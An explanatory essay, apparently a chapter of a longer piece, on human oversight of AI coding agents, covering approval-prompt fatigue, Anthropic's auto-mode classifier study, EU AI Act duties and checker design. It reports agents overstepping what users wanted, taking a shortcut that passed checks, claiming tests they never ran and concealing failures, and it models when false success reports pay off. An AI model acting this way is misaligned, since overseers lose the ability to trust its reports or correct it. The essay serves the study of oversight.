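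*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt gave too little information for a sound decision; a few involved both. These reports are weak evidence of how common the damage is, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

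If people's attention is limited, asking them to approve more actions can make them less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets tired. It concludes that a system should limit how many decisions it passes to the reviewer. Otherwise, an attacker could flood the reviewer with requests so that a harmful one gets through. This result is theoretical, and how well it applies in practice depends on how quickly people tire.

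### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic reported a direct test in August 2026, when it announced that *auto mode* would become the default on most of its Claude Code plans. In this mode, a *classifier*, an AI model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, replaces most permission prompts. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to classify a dangerous action as safe.

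Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran when a tester approved the command. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

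| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so adding their review to auto mode's classifier would have helped little.

Attention seems to have declined during the sessions. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. But the announcement does not say whether the dangerous prompt was timed at random. If it wasn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been people who clicked through quickly from the start. Fatigue within the session cannot explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands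 even early on. They may have been used to clicking through prompts in other work, or seen little reason to read them.

The testers had little reason to check the command carefully, because approving a deletion would not destroy any of their own work. Under the rule for worthwhile checks, a check that avoids no loss isn't worth any time. Some testers may have understood the command and approved it because they assumed it could do no harm in the test environment. People working on their own projects might therefore catch more than 13.6%.

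Other features of the design could have raised the catch rate. People who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care. The command was also clearly dangerous, whereas a harmful request in real work may look as routine as "python3 setup.py". It is hard to say which effects were stronger, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how many dangerous requests developers catch in their own work. The testers' skill is also uncertain. They are described as "professional testers" in Anthropic's text but as "paid developers" in the caption of a chart reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

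The choice of commands probably favoured the classifier in the comparison. In an earlier test by Anthropic, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change may not want it to overwrite the project's shared history. Users have an advantage over the classifier in such cases because they know what they meant, but this helps little when a command is dangerous whatever the user meant.

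The announcement also leaves out how many harmless requests the testers refused. If they refused 13.6% of those too, they were not distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused 3%, the rate among Claude Code users in general, their *d′* would be about 0.8. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for auto mode on the testers' other requests either, although auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions in the earlier tests.

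Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and used the experiment to justify a change to the product. The company reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is unlikely to be due to chance, but an independent team could test whether it persists with other commands and with people working on their own code. Willison, who accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

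Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids an artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

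### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that the high rate suggests many users approve by reflex. The approval rate is very weak evidence for that conclusion, though the experiment gives it some support.

As with reports, careful and careless reviewers can have the same approval rate. If two of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a user who refuses both and 28 harmless ones approves 97% of requests. A user who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but probably lets both dangerous ones through. A 97% approval rate would prove that users were missing dangerous requests only if more than 3% of requests were dangerous.

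The true share may well be lower. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. This is only a rough guide, because most irreversible actions are harmless, like sending an email that the user asked for, and some reversible ones are harmful. But the estimate suggests that even a perfect reviewer might approve nearly everything.

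Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. This suggests that they read plans, since people who approved everything by reflex would reject few. It doesn't show that they read single requests less carefully, because a plan contains many choices a user might want to change, such as which library to use, while a request to run one command usually leaves little to disagree with.

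### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

A user can supervise an agent by approving each action, or by letting it run and interrupting when something goes wrong. According to data Anthropic published in February 2026, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when the agent finishes, when it asks a question, or when the user stops it.

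Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy in which experienced users stop attending to routine requests and focus on the moments when the agent needs correcting. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections, which offers some support for this view.

The same figures could also mean that users trust the agent more and supervise it less. A user who has seen few problems may turn off the prompts and check the agent's work less often. Interruptions could still rise, because a user who no longer gets requests to refuse has to interrupt the agent to stop it midway. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more input, as Anthropic acknowledges. Some interruptions are unrelated to catching errors. In 17% of interruptions, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user already had enough help or wanted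 to do the next step themselves.

Part of the rise in automatic approval may come from the product's settings. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so any new user who changed that setting could only move toward automatic approval.

The data are not enough to determine which reading is right, because they do not record whether anyone was watching, whether an interruption prevented an error or how many errors went unnoticed. They also don't show that the people who approved automatically were the ones who interrupted more. The sample included only users who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the following February was an unusually heavy user and may have worked differently from the start.

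The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users left more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, and the user could examine the result when it ended, which makes the lack of interruptions less worrying. But in the longest turns, which ran for over 45 minutes, the agent could do much more damage before the user looked.

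Developers' accounts are mixed. Few of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed watched their agents work. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, but 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Respondents could choose both answers, and someone may well watch an agent closely on one task and ignore it on the next.

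### Approving steps, rules or plans

If reading every request takes too much attention, people could make some decisions in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond them.

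One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model had not approved, including all seven unnecessary ones. A third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Arrangement | Average prompts | Unnecessary actions blocked | Average time spent |
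|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| AI model approves some actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User writes rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The rules did worst, mainly because people seldom used them to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions that the assistant asked about. People who had written no rules approved between 40% and 46% of the same actions. It isn't clear why people who wrote rules approved more. Yan recruited some of the rules group later, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

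Of the 34 people who reviewed every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. The call was unnecessary, but many people may have welcomed it, so approving it was not necessarily a mistake. Excluding the call, this group blocked about 68% of the unnecessary actions.

That is five times the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's participants had no other work to do, read descriptions in plain language, and received an unnecessary request more than a third of the time. Anthropic's testers were in the middle of a coding task and saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Research on complacency and rare errors predicts that people would catch less under those conditions, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much each difference mattered. Cutting the number of prompts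 from 18 to ten also didn't appear to make Yan's participants refuse more, but 18 prompts are probably too few to cause much fatigue.

Another option is to ask people to approve the whole plan before the agent starts. *Waypoint* (2026) describes HULA, a system that required engineers to approve a coding plan first. The engineers approved 82% of the plans, though this does not show how carefully they read them. Approving a plan takes one decision instead of dozens, but it offers less protection if the agent later departs from the plan.

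*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents that operate a computer for the user. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely they involved the person. The 48 participants supervised agents on live websites, and the researchers measured how often the agents took problematic actions and how often people successfully intervened once such an action was visible.

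Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's interventions as much once something had gone wrong. The choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on how often people encountered problems than on whether they could correct them. No strategy was best on every measure of how participants felt about it.

Plans may therefore help mainly by preventing problems that people would otherwise have to notice. Participants' accounts suggest that to step in, they had to recognise when a risky moment needed their judgement, not just have a button to stop the agent. A developer who has approved the step "remove outdated invoice files" still has to notice if the agent starts deleting current ones.

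## Does weak scrutiny make human oversight ineffective?

The European Union's AI Act will require that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, but people often miss the errors they are meant to catch. Weak scrutiny makes oversight ineffective in one common arrangement, where a person reviews everything a machine does and there is no other safeguard against its errors. It does less harm when software makes the routine checks and people concentrate on the few decisions that need their knowledge or authority.

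### What the law expects of an overseer

The Act counts certain uses of AI in areas such as hiring, education and credit scoring as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, monitor them, interpret their output, overrule them, stop them and "remain aware" of automation bias. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

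According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must keep the systems' logs for at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act after late technical standards made compliance harder than expected. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, the duties probably won't cover a coding agent that repairs an invoicing program.

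Being aware of automation bias is also a weak standard for oversight. The students in Skitka's flight simulation knew that their computer aid missed events, but they still failed to watch for them.

Regulators could use checklists to test compliance, but *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) warns that these may fall short of the Act's goal of reducing risk. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that the overseer attended a course. To find out whether the overseer notices when to press it, someone has to plant errors and count how many the overseer catches.

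### Green's objection and the replies to it

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and argued that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green first claims that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. For example, London police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates.

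Green's second claim, which follows from the first, is that officials who believe a human reviewer will catch the errors may adopt a system they would otherwise reject. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, since a score cannot improve sentencing if it may not change any sentence.

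Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint in *Humanwashing*, comparing the phrase "human in the loop" to the vague environmental claims known as greenwashing. Some legal protections cover only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an organisation can avoid them by adding a nominal reviewer. According to a post on Verfassungsblog (2025), EU rules on human involvement also risk providing the appearance of oversight without the substance.

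Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to publish evidence that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions, and then to win public approval. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police, and does not want governments to let algorithms run without human involvement.

One reply is that Green defines oversight too narrowly, as a person's judgement when a particular decision is made. Gaube and colleagues agree that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, but they describe at least three layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one AI-written report, a system designer might look for falling accuracy over many cases, and a compliance officer might order retraining. Gaube and colleagues judge the whole arrangement by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

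When oversight has several layers, even a weak reviewer can be useful if the same fault recurs. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of occurrences has about a 95% chance of catching at least one of twenty, and one catch may be enough for the designer to fix the fault. This assumes that the reviewer's chance of catching each occurrence is independent of the others. A reviewer who doesn't know what the fault looks like will miss all twenty. Later chances also don't help if the first occurrence does serious damage, such as deleting the customer database.

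Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. Laux proposes designing institutions around distrust of overseers, for example by having them decide collectively and letting courts review their decisions.

Green's evidence also applies only partly to agents. A developer can check within minutes whether the tests ran, but nobody can know on the day of a hearing whether a defendant will commit another crime. Even for predictive systems, the evidence is mixed. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The claim that people cannot oversee machines is therefore too strong. Green's demand for evidence before adoption is still reasonable, and Article 14 does not explicitly require such evidence.

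### Does using agents erode the skill to oversee them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who hand work to agents get less practice in the critical thinking that checking requires. Their argument extends Bainbridge's point that operators lose skills they no longer use.

This argument assumes that using agents reduces skill and that less skilled people miss more errors. The evidence for the second assumption is fairly good. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment, for example, more skilled participants fixed more of the hidden defects.

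The evidence for the first is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those people weren't overseeing anything, and the result may show only that they worked less hard while they had help. Mitchell and colleagues also cite developers who say they struggle to stay attentive. They cite interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues too, in which some of the developers trusted an agent in a programming language they barely knew. Those interviews suggest that people check badly where they lack skill, but not that agents took the skill away. In the programming experiment, experience with agents made no measurable difference to how many defects people fixed, although 36 participants are too few to rule out a modest loss.

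Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise during the work. This difference is a good reason to expect that overseeing agents will be difficult, but it is not evidence about whether skills fade. A direct test would follow programmers for a year, randomly assign some of them to work without AI at regular intervals, and compare how many planted errors each group caught at the start and the end.

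Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose make sense even if the loss of skill turns out to be small. One is to plant known errors, which they call *canaries*, in an agent's output and see whether the reviewer catches them. An employer would need many canaries to measure this well, because a reviewer who catches 12 of 20 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 39% to 78%. They also acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people can learn to do well on a measure without doing the job better.

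### Four conditions for effective oversight

Passi is also an author of a primer from Data & Society, a research institute, so its conclusions are not independent support for the paper by Mitchell and colleagues. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and name four conditions for effective oversight of agents:

- *Knowledge* means understanding what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
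- *Observation* means being able to see and interpret what it did.
- *Control* means being able to limit or direct what it does.
- *Timely intervention* means stepping in before a small error grows.

Intervention depends on the other three conditions, but Passi and Singh found that companies that build agents concentrate on intervention and sometimes control. The researchers suggest this is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

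An overseer who checks only an agent's result can miss a faulty method. In one laboratory case, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then for the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the result fell within the accepted range and passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

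Access to the record may not be enough either. Passi and Singh describe another example, in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages totaled 7,230 words, or about half an hour of reading for one short answer.

A developer who has read only "All tests pass" has not seen the tests run, and may not know that agents sometimes report tests they never ran. Another approval prompt would not show the developer the test run or explain that such reports can be false.

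Passi and Singh did not measure how much each condition helps people catch errors. In experiments, better displays of agents' work made observation easier and people became faster and more confident, but they did not clearly find more errors. The four conditions are therefore more useful for explaining why an overseer failed than for predicting that one will succeed.

### Leaving routine review to software

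Others conclude that people should supervise less, but at better-chosen moments. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, would add a human checkpoint before an action if it is consequential and hard to reverse, if uncertainty is high, or if it affects people other than the user. Mitchell and colleagues would also let software check properties that need no judgement, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

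How much would a person add to an automatic checker? In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people missed 86.4% of dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11%. Suppose that either can block a command, and that people are as likely to catch a command the classifier misses as any other. Their errors are then independent, and the share that gets past both is

0.864 × 0.11 = 0.095, or 9.5%

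The person reduces the classifier's misses from 11% to 9.5%. The classifier contributes much more, reducing the person's misses from 86.4% to 9.5%.

Independence is an assumption, and the same two miss rates are compatible with very different results:

| How the errors overlap | Commands past both, per 1,000 dangerous ones | Extra catches by the person |
|---|---|---|
| The person misses everything the classifier misses | 110 | 0 |
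| As in Anthropic's experiment | 104 | 6 |
| Errors are independent | 95 | 15 |
| The person catches everything the classifier misses | 0 | 110 |

In the experiment, testers caught about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, perhaps because some harmful commands were hard for both to detect. People and the classifier could miss more of the same commands in ordinary use, because people have less reason to examine a command when they know a classifier has already allowed it.

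Fifteen extra catches may also require a lot of attention. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a person has to review about 67,000 requests for each extra catch. At five seconds a request, that takes more than 90 hours. Irreversible actions made up about 0.8% of the agents' actions in Anthropic's earlier sample. If the person reviews only those, and they include all the dangerous requests, each extra catch takes about 540 reviews, or 45 minutes. Some dangerous actions will fall outside any such category, but the time saved is large enough to support Shi and DiFranzo's selective checkpoints.

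It also matters whether the person or the classifier makes the final decision. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. If each approval had overruled the classifier, 86.4% of the dangerous commands would have gone through, the same as with no classifier. People might be more careful if they knew they were overruling a warning, but studies of decisions suggest that the problem is real. Wilson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce performance when the AI was better than the people and improve it otherwise.

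The bottom row of the table shows how a person could still help. Someone who catches only 136 commands in 1,000 could catch all 110 that the classifier misses, if they understood those best. This is unlikely, but people know things that a classifier can only infer, such as what they agreed to. A developer may also know that the tax rules changed this morning, so a repair that was correct under yesterday's instructions is now wrong.

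Some decisions call for human judgement no matter how accurate the software is. Green proposes relying mainly on an algorithm only when it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. Otherwise, he proposes keeping people in charge unless research shows that the algorithm helps them. Someone with the authority to stop the release should decide whether the invoicing program goes to customers, but that person does not have to be the one who reads every command.

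### Who checks the checker?

An automatic checker's verdict is itself a machine report. If a second AI system reviews the message "All tests pass" and marks it as accurate, the developer still has to decide whether to believe the second system. A third could check the second, and so on without end.

Shi and DiFranzo warn that an agent may generate both the explanation and the validation of its own work. Of the 63 public research papers and technical documents they examined, 40 clearly described how agents' access to tools was managed, 37 clearly described records of what agents did, and only four clearly described a validator independent of the agent. The sample was not representative, and companies may have safeguards that they don't publish, but an outsider often cannot tell whether a checker is independent.

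The regress can end because each independent check reduces the remaining risk. About 21% of the claims that FaithDetector examined were unfaithful, but about 3% of the claims it passed were. An equally good second checker with independent errors would reduce that to about 0.5%. If the second checker makes exactly the same mistakes, perhaps because it uses the same model, the figure stays at about 3%. The developer can stop adding checks when another check would cost more than the loss it would prevent.

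A simple, direct check is often better than another opinion. Software that runs the tests and records the result also produces a machine report, but it doesn't have to interpret the agent's account. A developer can check this software by deliberately breaking the program and confirming that the tests fail.

People can also test the checker by sampling. If a reviewer carefully examines 300 randomly chosen reports that the checker passed and finds no false ones, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of passed reports are false, assuming they missed nothing. This is a more promising use of limited attention than skimming thousands of reports, though the reviewer has to repeat it when the agent or the checker changes.

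### Could training reward convincing reports?

Weak scrutiny may also affect how future agents behave. Developers commonly train language models by having people rate answers and making highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If raters can't tell a true report of success from a false one, they reward both, and the model may learn to write reports that convince people. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop in which tired overseers approve fluent accounts, the approval counts as success in training, and later agents write accounts that are easier to approve without thinking.

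A simple model shows why the catch rate matters. Suppose a model earns one point when a rater accepts its claim of success, nothing when it admits failure, and loses *k* points when the rater catches a false claim. If raters catch a share *d* of false claims, then a false claim after a failed task earns on average

(1 − *d*) − *d* × *k*

If raters catch a share *d* of false claims, the penalty for a caught claim is *k* times the reward for success, and admitting failure earns nothing, then admitting failure is the better strategy only when *k* is greater than (1 − *d*) ÷ *d*. If raters catch a quarter of false claims, the penalty must be more than three times the reward. If they catch 13.6%, it must be more than six times the reward, and with no penalty, lying is the better strategy at any catch rate below 100%. Developers could also give points for admitting failure, or score reports by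 comparing them with the log, so that the reward doesn't depend on what a rater notices.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the loop exists but do not test it. They cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that were more *sycophantic*, meaning readier to agree with the user. They also cite an analysis in which users gave favourable ratings to conversations that had made their beliefs or actions less realistic. These findings suggest that ratings can reward undesirable behaviour, but they concern conversation rather than reports of completed work. Guo and colleagues show that agents conceal failures and suggest that training rewards answers that look complete, but they do not trace the behaviour to raters.

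Some evidence also goes against a strong version of the concern. In Sediqin and colleagues' tests, the newer Opus and GPT Sol models were less likely to claim success after failing than the versions they replaced. Developers may have trained those models specifically to report honestly, so even if the loop exists, they may be able to counteract it.

### Who takes the blame?

When an overseer misses an error, the people who set up the system can blame the overseer. Green describes a case in which Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies that had produced the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so an officer who rejected every match would nearly always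 have been right. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

Passi and Singh call nominal overseers "moral crumple zones", a term from the researcher Madeleine Elish. These overseers absorb blame for failures that others shaped, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

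Overseers can still bear some responsibility for what they miss. Accountability made the students in the flight simulation more careful, and a developer who has time to check, a link to the log and a reason for doubt is partly responsible for releasing a faulty program. Passi and Singh say employers should assign oversight only if they also provide the time, training and authority to do it. Article 26 will impose a similar duty on organisations that use high-risk systems, but it does not settle who pays for the harm. Wilson and colleagues note that the EU has withdrawn a proposed directive on liability for AI.

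The customers who receive wrong invoices are in an even weaker position, because they cannot see the log and may not know that an agent was involved. Only one of the 63 documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined clearly described how someone could challenge an agent's action.

An employer can work out in advance whether an overseer has a fair chance of catching errors. If agents deliver a hundred reports a day and each takes six minutes to check, one developer would need ten hours a day to check them all. If a false report gets through under that workload, most of the blame belongs to whoever assigned the work.
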